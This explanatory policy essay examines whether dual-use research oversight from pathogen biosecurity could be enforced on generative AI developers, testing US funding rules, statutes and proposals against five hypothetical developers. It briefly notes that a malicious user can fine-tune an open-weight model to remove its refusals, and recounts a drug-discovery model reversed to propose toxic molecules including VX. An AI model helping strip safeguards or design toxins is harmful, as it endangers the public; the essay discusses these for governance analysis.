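# Enforcing dual-use research oversight on generative AI development

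## What dual-use research oversight is and what makes a rule enforceable

Dual-use research oversight is the system governments, funders and research institutions use to examine legitimate scientific work that someone could misuse to cause serious harm. It developed in biology, especially for experiments on dangerous pathogens. A scientist who plans such an experiment has to flag it, a committee weighs the likely benefit against the danger, and a funder or regulator decides whether the work may go ahead and in what form.

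Generative AI, software that learns from large bodies of data to produce text, images, computer code or biological sequences, raises a similar worry because a model that helps a vaccine designer may also help someone who wants to make a weapon. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) proposed putting AI research under the same kind of review. Even if such a rule were wise, it might not bind the people who build AI, since many take no public money, many work outside the country that makes the rule, and some need little more than a downloaded model and a decent computer. Other proposals would put statutory duties on large developers, require licences, or control synthetic DNA and sensitive data rather than the models. Some people oppose any binding control.

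### Two meanings of "dual use"

The biological sense of "dual use" comes mainly from *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink Report after the geneticist Gerald Fink. He chaired the committee that wrote it for the National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academies. The report described a "dual use" dilemma, in which the techniques that yield medicines can also yield weapons. For example, methods for making weakened live vaccines against viruses can also have offensive applications. The technique alone is therefore not enough to distinguish safe biology from dangerous biology.

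Taken alone, that idea covers most of modern biology, and the US government soon had to narrow it. It set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of the kind the committee had recommended. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, the board's charter of March 2004 still referred broadly to legitimate research that "may be misused" to threaten public health or national security. In 2007 the board defined a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). This is research that, based on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

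That definition depends mostly on the words "reasonably" and "directly". "Reasonably" excludes far-fetched scenarios, and "directly" excludes results that could hurt people only after many further discoveries. The scale of the harm also matters. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of the kitchen knife, which is used in at least half of knife crimes but which no one would submit for review. (They credit the definition to the Fink committee. The idea is certainly the committee's, but the board presented the criterion as its own.) Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, still defines the term in nearly the same way.

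Export law uses "dual-use" differently, for items with both civil and military applications, including use in weapons of mass destruction. *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries. Under such regimes, an exporter must obtain a licence before shipping a listed item, to keep it from hostile buyers.

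Export control applies to an item when it crosses a border, and the decision depends on who will receive it. DURC review applies to a research activity before or while it happens, and the decision depends on what the result would allow anyone to do. Selling a large fermenter abroad raises an export control question, while making an influenza virus spread more easily in a university laboratory raises a DURC question, even if nothing leaves the building and no military is interested.

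AI policy has blurred the two. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used the label "dual-use foundation models" for general-purpose AI that might help with weapons or cyberattacks. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act does not use the term for AI models, as the Centre for Future Generations points out. Both the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU's export regulation exclude software that is "generally available to the public", which fairly describes a model anyone can download. The Centre treats the classification of general-purpose AI under these regimes as an open question.

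### The seven outcomes and how they became rules

The National Academies committee did not stop at a general warning. It named seven "experiments of concern" that ought to go through review before anyone carried them out, and in 2007 NSABB recast them as seven experimental outcomes. The current US rule, the US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), or High-Risk Life Sciences Policy for short, contains almost the same list. It covers research that seeks one of these outcomes, achieves it, or runs a substantial risk of achieving it, where serious harm to society could follow:

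1. making the harmful consequences of a biological agent worse;
2. disrupting immunity to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other countermeasures, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible;
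7. generating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent.

The list has undergone small but substantive edits over the years. The committee's original seven included "weaponization", with the synthesis of smallpox virus as the example. NSABB dropped that heading and added the susceptibility of hosts and the revival of extinct agents. Its seventh outcome also covered creating a novel pathogen. The seventh outcome in the 2026 list omits the word "novel", though a footnote to the first outcome covers mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), a virologist's commentary in favour of the policy, traces most of the seven back to the 2004 report.

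A list of outcomes, unlike a list of methods, still applies when somebody invents a new method, but it requires someone to predict the result before the experiment begins. A virologist who swaps a gene in a known virus can often make a decent guess, while somebody who trains a general-purpose AI model may have much less idea what it will be able to do.

The National Academies committee found that no national or international review body at the time had the authority to weigh a proposed experiment's potential for misuse before it took place. It proposed using the biosafety committees that some 400 institutions already had for work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers would tick an extra box on the form they already submitted. The local committee would either clear the project or refer it to a national advisory panel and, as a last resort,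 to the director of the National Institutes of Health. Scientists and journals would regulate publication themselves, because the National Academies committee feared that vague official categories of sensitive information would deter people from useful defensive research.

The experiments that turned these proposals into policy all concerned influenza. In 2005 a team published a reconstruction of the 1918 Spanish influenza virus. Grinbaum and Adomaitis recount that the team first described its motive as "historical curiosity" and added a public-health purpose late in revision, and that a lively dispute followed. In 2011 and 2012 two groups reported altering the H5N1 bird influenza virus so that it passed through the air between mammals. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. Critics doubted that any benefit could justify making a potentially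 pandemic virus that had not existed before. A research moratorium followed, along with publication restrictions that lasted a few months. The US government issued a DURC policy for federal funders in 2012 and another for research institutions in 2014. In 2014 it also froze funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, and lifted the freeze in 2017 after the health department published a framework for reviewing them.

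### How developers build and release generative AI

A pathogen experiment has a physical location, stored samples and usually a grant number. But different people can carry out the stages of AI development in different places, so it matters a good deal which stage a rule applies to.

The first stage is pre-training. A developer starts with a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. The developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting a missing piece of the data, such as the next fragment of a word in a text or the next letter in a stretch of DNA. A network trained this way on text, code and images can become a general-purpose model, and those at or near the highest capability of their time are called frontier models. A network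 trained on DNA or protein sequences becomes a biological AI model, which can predict the properties of biological molecules or design new ones.

Pre-training needs data, algorithms and computing power. The Centre for Future Generations notes that data and algorithms are intangible and can be shared with almost no effort, while computing power is physical. An advanced model needs thousands of specialised chips, wired together in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Developers can rent this hardware from cloud companies instead of owning it; OpenAI, for example, has trained its models on Microsoft's machines. So even when a model is expensive to train, the firm that trains it may not own the hardware.

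The next stage is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. Companies fine-tune a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous ones. A hospital might then fine-tune the assistant to handle medical notes, and a malicious user might do it to remove the refusals. Fine-tuning usually costs a small fraction of what pre-training costs. In 2023 a Stanford group fine-tuned a small published model into a capable assistant called Alpaca, which its makers found "surprisingly small and easy/cheap to reproduce" (quoted in Grinbaum and Adomaitis).

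Developers also choose how to release a model. A company can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers send requests over the internet. It can then log the requests, refuse some of them, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model. It can instead publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone who downloads the file can run it on private hardware, fine-tune it, and pass copies along, and the developer cannot see what they do or recall the copies. Managed access is an intermediate option in which the developer gives a sensitive model only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. None of these arrangements is leak-proof, and the Centre for Future Generations warns that attackers might steal a closed model.

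In 2004 the National Research Council committee thought nobody could physically restrict dangerous pathogens and biotechnology the way states restrict fissile material. Published model weights are even harder to contain than a virus, because people can copy them without having to grow anything.

### Five tests of enforceability

The five tests below are for sorting proposals and do not appear in any statute or policy. Each describes one way a rule on dangerous research can fail to bind anyone.

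To be enforceable, a rule first needs legal force. A statute, regulation or contract (here including a grant agreement) must oblige someone to act. Much of what is called biosecurity governance lacks legal force. In Zhang's comparison of the main instruments, the World Health Organization's 2022 framework for responsible life science is non-binding and the international standard for managing laboratory risks is voluntary, but the EU's export regulation is binding law.

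An enforceable rule must also have an identifiable duty-holder, a person or organisation that the rule obliges to act and that an authority can penalise for not acting. In a laboratory, the obvious duty-holders are the principal investigator and their employer. AI work involves more parties. Grinbaum and Adomaitis count the programmers who design the base model, those who design its control layers, the people who select the training data, the manufacturer of the finished system, intermediaries that build on it, and the final user. If a rule places a duty on "AI developers" in general, each of them can claim that another is responsible.

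A breach must also be detectable. The Soviet Union was an original party to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, yet according to the National Research Council it went on to run the largest biological weapons complex ever created, employing more than 60,000 people by the early 1990s. The treaty was legally binding and the states it bound were easy to identify, but it had no verification mechanism and still has none, as Zhang notes. In AI, a frontier training run is hard to hide because it fills a data centre, but a fine-tuning run on a home computer leaves almost nothing for an outsider to see.

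The fourth test is whether the sanction outweighs the gain. A rule deters a calculating person only if p × S > G, where p is the chance that an authority catches and proves a breach, S is what the violator then loses, and G is what the violator gains. If the authority catches and proves one breach in twenty, the penalty has to be more than twenty times the gain. S also depends on who the violator is. Five years without federal grants could end a university scientist's career but would mean nothing to a company that has never applied for one. A fine will not deter someone set on mass murder, so a rule has to keep the model or the materials out of that person's reach, and the sanction has to deter whoever might supply them.

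Finally, an enforceable rule must reach the place where the work is done. In 2004, the National Academies committee wrote of its own proposals for biology that domestic oversight "will ultimately afford little protection if it is not adopted internationally". More than two decades later, Zhang's model national programme excluded private research that spans several jurisdictions. However, a government can sometimes put pressure on a foreign developer through money, customers or chips that the developer cannot easily get elsewhere.

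The tests depend on one another. If violations can't be detected, p is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter them. A foreign developer with no assets or business in the country may face an S close to zero, even if it breaks the rule openly and often. Most real rules meet the tests only to some degree, and a rule can pass all five and still be bad if it stops valuable work or targets the wrong danger.

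### Five test cases

What a rule can do depends heavily on whom it is meant to govern. Five hypothetical developers illustrate this for a rule made by the United States.

1. *The university group.* A team with federal grants fine-tunes a genome model, a biological AI model trained on DNA sequences, in order to study viruses. The work is in silico research, meaning that it happens wholly by computation, with no laboratory stage. The team has a named investigator, an employer and a funder.

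2. *The frontier company.* A large American firm trains general-purpose models at the edge of current capability and sells access to them through servers it controls. It does not depend on research grants. It does have known premises, a great deal of revenue to lose, and training runs too big to conceal easily.

3. *The small biology company.* An American start-up with private investors and a few dozen staff trains a biological AI model, using far less computing power than a frontier developer, and publishes the weights. From that day it has no more control over the model than anyone else.

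4. *The foreign company.* A firm abroad publishes the weights of a strong general-purpose model, and Americans can download it the same day. It may have no office or assets in the United States. It may also rely on American chips, cloud services or customers, and much depends on whether it does.

5. *The individual at home.* Someone downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on a personal computer. There is no funder, no employer and no announcement, and possibly no one else who knows.

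The individual cannot fine-tune a model until somebody has published one. The third and fourth cases matter more than the companies' size suggests, because a rule that stopped the publisher would also stop the individual, at least until another publisher released a model.

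## How laboratory rules get their force and where it ends

American scientists who work with dangerous pathogens are subject to several sets of rules, and the consequences of ignoring them vary widely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, some are requirements and others only guidelines, some apply only to listed agents, and some only to federally funded work. A proposal to put AI developers under "the same rules as laboratories" could therefore mean anything from voluntary recommendations to requirements enforced by the threat of prison.

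### Guidance, funding conditions and statute

Guidance is the weakest layer of laboratory rules. Two federal health agencies publish the standard American safety manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, as advice. It sets out which cabinets, clothing and building designs suit which organisms. A privately funded laboratory may alarm its insurers by ignoring it, but that alone does not break federal law.

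Such advice becomes binding once a funder writes it into a grant. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research in the United States, calls its rules for work on recombinant and synthetic genetic material "Guidelines", but they are a term and condition of award (NIH, 2026). An institution that does this work with NIH support must register a biosafety committee with the agency and report significant accidents, illnesses and violations within thirty days, and some exposures immediately. In August 2026 NIH proposed extending the rules to biomedical laboratory work with biohazards generally. It also proposed that an official of each institution sign an assurance of compliance, which NIH would have to approve. The new version would still bind only institutions with NIH support.

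A funding condition works much like a clause in a contract. Because the recipient agreed to it, the government needs no new statute and can punish a breach by ending the payments, usually without first proving the breach in court. But the condition does not bind a laboratory that never took the money.

A statute binds people whether or not they agreed to it. The main example in this field is the Federal Select Agent Program, which the health and agriculture departments run jointly. Congress gave it most of its present shape in 2002, after the anthrax letters of 2001. The program covers several dozen pathogens and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus. Anyone who wants to hold one must register the laboratory, and the FBI checks each person who will have access. Inspectors visit, and the laboratory must report any theft, loss or release. A few kinds of experiment need approval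 in advance, such as making a listed agent resistant to a drug that doctors rely on to control the disease. Someone who knowingly possesses a listed agent without registration faces up to five years in prison. The maximum is ten years for people whom the law bars from access, such as fugitives. The statute also allows civil fines, originally capped at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, and the government adjusts these caps for inflation.

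All of this applies regardless of who pays for the research, but only to what is on the list. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond those in this programme. The list consists of physical things, including some DNA and RNA molecules if they could produce an infectious form of a listed virus. A computer file with the same sequence is not a select agent, and neither is a model that could write the file.

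### The High-Risk Life Sciences Policy, from proposal to penalty

The High-Risk Life Sciences Policy belongs wholly to the middle layer. It grew out of Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025. The order required the White House science office to revise or replace the 2024 policy, which NIH had planned to start applying the next day, according to *NOT OD 25 061*. Instead, NIH's June 2025 notice, *NOT OD 25 127*, terminated funding for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in countries of concern or countries without adequate oversight. It suspended funding for all other research of that kind. The great strength of a funding condition is speed, and this notice came about six weeks after the order, with no vote in Congress.

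The new policy sorts research into two categories. "Dangerous gain-of-function research" is work that meets the seven-outcome test, and no federal agency may fund it. "Potential" dangerous gain-of-function research could lead to one of those outcomes, and an agency may fund it after review. Research counts as "potential" if experts in the field would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

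Review begins with the principal investigator, the scientist who leads the project. Before applying for federal money, the investigator must decide whether the proposal falls into either category and attest to that decision in writing. If it might fall into one, the investigator turns to the institution's review entity, a committee of at least five people with life science expertise and no conflict of interest. Together they write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the application is submitted. A designated official at the institution also certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.

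The funding agency then checks the attestations and looks for anything the applicants missed. If it is considering a project with dangerous potential, the investigator and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. Both go to a single government-wide body of officials and subject experts. It is officially called the independent third-party review body, although the funding agencies set it up. It has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. In a declared emergency, or where national security is at stake, agency heads can request an expedited review within 30 days. The body mainly has to establish that the experiment, as changed by the plan, stays out of the prohibited category. Under the policy's definitions, a risk mitigation plan cannot be a plan for carrying out dangerous gain-of-function research more safely.

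After the award, the committee reviews the project at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the investigator must stop it immediately and notify the committee, the designated official and the funding agency within 24 hours. This duty partly makes up for the difficulty of predicting results, because scientists must act on a harmful result even if they honestly expected a harmless one.

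The process is most vulnerable when an investigator submits a negative attestation, declaring that a project raises no such concern. The project then skips the risk-benefit analysis and the government-wide review unless somebody at the institution or the agency disagrees. As a check, the review body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year.

The earlier formula for deterrence, p × S > G, gives a rough estimate of how much these audits deter. If the review body audits the full 25% and every audit of a false attestation exposes it, p is 0.25 and the penalty has to exceed four times the gain. If audits expose only half of the false attestations they examine, p falls to 0.125 and the penalty has to exceed eight times the gain. Even at the full rate, a scientist who files one false attestation a year for four years has roughly a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of escaping every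 audit. The 25% is also a maximum, and the policy sets no minimum, so the review body could audit almost nothing and still comply.

The penalties are heavy for anyone who depends on grants. An investigator or institution that violates the policy may immediately lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Agencies may treat an individual's violation as the employer's, so universities have good reason to monitor their staff. Five years without federal money could close much of a medical school, so officials may hesitate to punish hundreds of uninvolved researchers for one laboratory's conduct.

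### The False Claims Act

A false attestation can also lead to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, a Civil War statute against defrauding the federal government. Someone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment, or a false statement material to one, owes up to three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A private whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers.

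Much of the litigation is about whether a false statement was "material". A defendant can argue that the government would have paid anyway, so the false statement made no difference. To pre-empt this argument, the High-Risk Life Sciences Policy calls for every life sciences grant or contract to include a term in which the recipient confirms that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. The term strengthens the government's case but does not guarantee success, because the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that such a label is relevant but not decisive. Mondaq's legal analysis *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) lists potential liability under the act among the policy's significant enforcement risks.

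Universities have reason to take the threat of a False Claims Act suit seriously. In 2019 Duke University paid $112.5 million to settle one over falsified research data in grant applications and reports. The whistleblower, a former employee, received more than $33 million. The case had nothing to do with pathogens, but a false biosafety attestation could in principle lead to the same kind of suit. The reward matters as much as the damages because it gives colleagues a motive to report misconduct that a government auditor would never see.

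The act requires knowing falsehood, and the new policy may have made that harder to prove. According to Mondaq, the government moved from a model based mainly on lists of pathogens to a broader, risk-based one that could cover any biological agent. It is easier to establish whether a freezer contains a listed agent than to show that an investigator knew, or recklessly ignored, that a harmful outcome was reasonably likely. Competent virologists can disagree about how likely such an outcome is. The change therefore brought more research under the rules but gave investigators more room to defend a wrong prediction as an honest mistake.

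### Where the policy stops

The US Government acknowledges in the policy's first footnote that "additional statutory action is required" to stop dangerous gain-of-function research by all American entities. An interagency working group is to explore regulation, legislation or other measures for privately funded work. The CITI Program, which provides compliance training for researchers, notes that Executive Order 14292 separately called for a strategy on research without federal funding. Fourteen months after the order, the White House still described that task as future work.

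The rules bind a laboratory only if it takes federal money, whatever its legal form. Companies, partnerships and sole proprietorships all count as research institutions if they conduct life sciences research. Those that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, with a warning that failure to do so "may affect future eligibility for federal funding and contracting". The warning may well influence a biotechnology firm that hopes to sell vaccines to the government, but it gives a firm with only private customers little reason to change its plans.

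The ban is incomplete even at a university that depends on federal grants. The university must evaluate all its life sciences research, whoever funds it, and report any privately funded dangerous work to its main federal funder every year. But it is only "strongly encouraged" to have procedures that would prevent or stop that work.

The most important limit for AI is that the policy does not ban purely computational research, such as building models and software or designing new biological agents with them, except where an "entity of concern" takes part. The policy does apply if a proposal includes plans to create or modify a dangerous agent on the basis of computational results. If no entity of concern was involved, a team could train a model, use it to redesign a virus's surface protein and store the designs without doing anything the policy forbids. It would come under the policy once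 it proposed to build the virus.

Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) observed that the policy alludes to the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous biological projects. The White House science office is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The group may lead to rules later, but it places no duty on any developer now.

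Research that the policy does not prohibit can still be subject to it. The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, so a federally funded modeller still seems to need an attestation. Investigators must also consider "informational" risks, and the societal harms the policy covers can include information hazards, meaning knowledge that is dangerous in itself. But the prohibited category includes only research "with a biological agent", a term that covers microorganisms, infectious material and their components, and probably not a sequence in a data file. It therefore seems that a computational biologist could truthfully file a negative attestation for a model that designs dangerous viruses.

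The exception for entities of concern depends on who does the research and where, not on how dangerous the model might be. It covers research in a country of concern, or research outside the United States by a listed institution or individual.

The 2024 policy treated computation in much the same way. It encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee in silico research that might yield models able to help directly with the design of a dangerous pathogen. The 2026 policy drops that encouragement and adds the exception for entities of concern and the monitoring group. The old policy did not require an American university to put a purely domestic modelling project through dual-use review, and the new one requires only the attestation.

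There is a reasonable case for limiting review to laboratory work. The Congressional Research Service notes that someone would have to synthesise and test an AI-generated design before anyone could know whether it had any practical use. Until then no infectious material exists, and reviewing every computational study would take up a lot of committee time for designs that mostly would not work. But the case depends on whoever builds the agent also being subject to review. If the designer publishes the model, someone with no federal grant can synthesise and test its designs, and the policy does not cover that person. The government's separate DNA screening policy places responsibilities on companies that sell synthetic DNA and on their customers, but the Congressional Research Service observes that it does not necessarily place any on developers of biological design tools or AI models.

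### The missing implementation guidance

Much of this procedure still depends on documents that agencies have to write. Under the policy, federal funders were to issue oversight guidance to research institutions within 120 days, by 17 November 2026. Departments and agencies have 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance specific to their missions, and institutions have the same 180 days to set up their review committees. The government-wide review body was due within 90 days, by 18 October 2026. NIH committed to the 120-day deadline in its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

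NIH appears to have missed it. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate: Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a running list for the school's researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist on 24 November 2026 and advised institutions to keep monitoring agency guidance. A university's compliance page is only indirect evidence, and some other agency may have been quicker. But the list was evidently current, since it included an NIH notice of 16 November. It also recorded that NIH issued its guidance on the DNA screening policy on 13 November, eight days after the White House released that policy. NIH can evidently move fast when the instructions are simple enough, and telling grantees which suppliers to buy from is much simpler than telling them how to predict what a virus will do.

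Meanwhile, the suspension under Executive Order 14292 continues. NIH says projects already identified as potential dangerous gain-of-function research will stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements. So the rule that bound NIH-funded scientists in late November 2026 was mostly this pause, and nobody can yet judge how well the new attestations and audits work.

### How well institutions obeyed earlier rules

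The evidence on the older rules consists more of particular failures than of compliance rates. A well-known failure under the Select Agent Program occurred at Texas A&M University. In 2006 a worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, from a listed agent, and the university did not report the infection, although the law required it to. The infection became known the following year, after an outside watchdog group requested the records. Federal regulators suspended the university's work with listed agents, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. Regulators could enforce the statute once they knew about the breach, but they had not found it themselves.

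They also had trouble counting accidents. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined cases in which laboratories wrongly thought they had killed a pathogen. Its August 2016 report said the Select Agent Program knew of 10 such incidents between 2003 and 2015. The GAO found 11 more and concluded that the true total was unknown, partly because the programme did not ask laboratories to identify such incidents on its reporting forms. The programme also enforced its rules inconsistently. It had referred incidents at various laboratories for further investigation, but did not refer two from 2014 at laboratories belonging to the health department, which helps run the programme.

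Oversight through funding has suffered more from vague definitions. Under the health department's 2017 framework, agencies had to refer a project for special review if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced pandemic pathogen. In January 2023 the GAO reported that the department had no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so funders could not apply it consistently. By then the department had reviewed only three projects. Perhaps very little research qualified, but without a clear standard outsiders cannot tell whether few projects were dangerous or agencies failed to refer those that were. The 2026 policy's "non-trivial likelihood" is somewhat more specific, but it still leaves a good deal to judgement.

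The most instructive example of a five-year funding ban is the one imposed on EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed part of an NIH grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In August 2021, EcoHealth submitted a progress report that had been due in September 2019. The health department's inspector general examined three NIH awards to EcoHealth, worth about $8 million, and reported in January 2023 that neither NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively. The auditors also found about $89,000 in costs that the grants did not allow. EcoHealth disputed much of the criticism. The department suspended it from federal funding in May 2024 and barred it for five years in January 2025.

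So the government does use this penalty, and an organisation that depends on federal money could hardly survive it. But more than five years passed between the missed report and the ban, while Congress and the press were paying EcoHealth unusual attention. A ban on a little-known laboratory might have taken longer. Routine audits are also few. An inspector general's audit series on whether NIH grantees spend research money properly, announced in June 2026, has three active projects, according to Harvard Medical School, and should finish in the 2028 financial year.

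These cases were also based on something physical or financial, such as a sick worker, a live sample or an overdue grant report. A privately funded team training a biological AI model may produce none of these.

### The five developers under the policy

Of the five test cases, the High-Risk Life Sciences Policy clearly binds only the university group that fine-tunes a genome model. Its investigator must attest, its employer has obligations of its own, and the group has a great deal of funding to lose. The policy does not prohibit the fine-tuning itself, however capable the resulting model, because that work is purely computational. It constrains the group only once they propose to make or alter a virus. Whether it restricts publishing the weights is less clear. Under the policy, institutions "will avoid public release of information compromising national security", and an agency could try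 to apply that phrase to a model file, but the policy does not mention weights.

The frontier company takes no research grants, so the policy does not cover it. That could change if it accepted a federal contract for life sciences research, because the required terms apply to contracts as well as grants. The company would then have to evaluate its life sciences research and report any dangerous gain-of-function work, much as a university does, but it would not have to submit a general-purpose training run for review. The government could write a broader condition into its purchases of AI services, but that would be a new rule, and it would bind the company only if the company wanted government business.

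The small biology company's duties depend on its source of funding. With only private money, it receives just the encouragement and the warning about future eligibility, both of which concern work with biological agents that it may never handle. If it took a federal small-business research grant, it would take on the full set of duties. It could still train its model and publish the weights, because the in silico provision applies equally to universities and start-ups.

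A ban on American funding does not affect a foreign company that has no American award and never sought one. If the company's country is on the list of countries of concern, American agencies may not fund life sciences research there, including computational research, but this does not stop the company from publishing a model. On the most natural reading, it also does not stop an American university from downloading the model, because the definition concerns where and by whom the research is done, and the university would be doing its own research in the United States.

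The individual at home has no award, employer or review committee, so there is nobody to hold responsible under the policy. Other laws do apply. The criminal penalties for unregistered possession of a select agent bind everyone in the country, and the federal ban on biological weapons covers attempts, so prosecutors who could prove intent would not have to wait for a finished weapon. But fine-tuning a downloaded model breaks neither law by itself. Unless investigators learn of the person's intentions some other way, nobody has a legal reason to look until the person tries to obtain a physical agent or the DNA to make one.

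## The case for extending dual-use review to generative AI

The High-Risk Life Sciences Policy hardly applies to purely computational research, and some researchers think dual-use review should cover it. Grinbaum and Adomaitis, of the French public research centre CEA-Saclay, make the broadest proposal. They would classify powerful generative AI research as DURC, including research on large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. They argue that the definition of DURC does not rule out applying it to computing.

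Unlike AI models, most pathogens exist in nature. Grinbaum and Adomaitis respond that scientists created the airborne H5N1 viruses, and that this was what alarmed people. They also find biology a closer comparison than nuclear energy. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare, closely monitored materials and usually a government. By 2023, individual researchers could cheaply adapt a published language model, much as catalogues of standard genetic parts had earlier opened synthetic biology to amateurs.

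They add that a model can have the potential for misuse even if its users are unaware of it. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes a case that supports them. Urbina's company used a generative model to propose new medicines, with a scoring system that penalised toxicity. As an exercise for a conference, the researchers reversed the scoring to reward toxicity, and in under six hours the model proposed about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. They did not synthesise any of them, so nobody knows how many of the new ones would work. Still, a committee that looked only at the company's purpose would have had no reason to object to the model.

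### The seven outcomes applied to language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrote each of the seven outcomes to fit generative AI. In biology, the second outcome is a virus that disrupts immunity or defeats a vaccine. In their version, language models produce content that gets past society's defences, such as fact-checking, content moderation and watermarks (hidden marks that identify machine-made text).

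This analogy holds up fairly well, since in both cases something gets past a defence that people rely on. But a reviewer can ask whether a particular experiment is likely to make a virus resistant to a vaccine, while the language-model version describes a whole industry outpacing its countermeasures, which no single training run causes. A committee could use a narrower version that covered only projects meant to defeat detection tools.

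The fifth outcome, a change in the hosts an agent can infect, has a weaker parallel in AI. Grinbaum and Adomaitis replace it with the falling cost of building and running models, which lets more people misuse them. This shifts the concern from possible victims to possible attackers. Low cost is a good reason to worry about AI, but it applies to every cheap model, including one that only summarises football results.

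The original list was useful because most biology fell outside it. The rewritten list takes in nearly all language model research, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept this. They stress that the classification would not mean a ban and might lead only to self-regulation. But a committee that had to review every language model would again be reviewing things merely because they could be misused, which is also true of kitchen knives.

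### Shared responsibility and the lack of "teeth"

Grinbaum and Adomaitis also want the framework to settle who is answerable when a model causes harm. They would spread responsibility along the chain from programmers to users. They think a developer's responsibility for a model should be limited, like a parent's for a child, because unlimited responsibility would keep models permanently childish. This is reasonable as a matter of fairness, but an authority enforcing such a rule needs to know in advance whom it can penalise for what. Grinbaum and Adomaitis call for criteria to divide the responsibility but do not supply them.

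They also recommend that developers test models for deliberate abuse, have independent people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and publish the results alongside the model. Developers should check training data for bias and quality, watermark the output, and avoid filtering it so heavily that the language becomes sterile. The testing resembles dual-use review. The other measures mostly concern product quality or the health of public language, and none of the recommendations gives anyone the power to stop a project.

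Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge the weakness of their proposal. They see a lack of "teeth" in any governance framework for generative AI because the main developers do not depend on public money, entering the field costs little, and the work is international. They add that some developers might also work in secret.

They still think the label is worth having, mainly for its political value. If governments officially treated language models as DURC, they would be acknowledging how much the technology can affect society. Scientists, lawyers and the public would also have common terms for debating it. Common terms are a realistic hope, since biosecurity researchers have already turned the same list of outcomes into criteria for AI models.

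The dual-use label's record in biology is less encouraging about its political value. Grinbaum and Adomaitis themselves report that NSABB's recommendations had no lasting impact on science, although they became part of official policy. One reason was that their wording asked scientists to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios across fourteen categories of damage. If the label changed little in a field where funders could withdraw grants, it may change even less among companies that have no grants to lose.

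### A narrower version for biological capabilities

Many of these difficulties are smaller if review covers only biology. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) asked what an AI model would have to do to help someone achieve each outcome in the 2024 US policy. The table compares some of their answers with those of Grinbaum and Adomaitis, which are in the middle column.

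| Outcome in biology | Counterpart for language models | Counterpart for biological capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine | Content that existing safeguards fail to catch | Designing viral proteins or genomes that escape existing immunity |
| Changes which hosts an agent can infect | Falling costs that let more people misuse models | Designing changes that turn an animal pathogen into a human one |
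| Makes an agent harder to detect | Unpredictable behaviour without robust controls | Designing working sequences that DNA screening does not recognise |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Growing dependence on AI-generated content | Designing agents that affect particular groups of people |

The right-hand column is easier to apply because each entry describes something a model either can or cannot do. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, scientists had fully realised and validated only one of their examples, the design of viral variants that evade immunity.

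The proposal to extend dual-use review to generative AI defines danger by capability rather than by a list of pathogens. A list gives clear rules but can't anticipate new threats. Modern biotechnology often uses parts of one organism to give another a new trait, so a model could help create something dangerous that is on no list. The proposal would keep such lists for controlling access to whole organisms.

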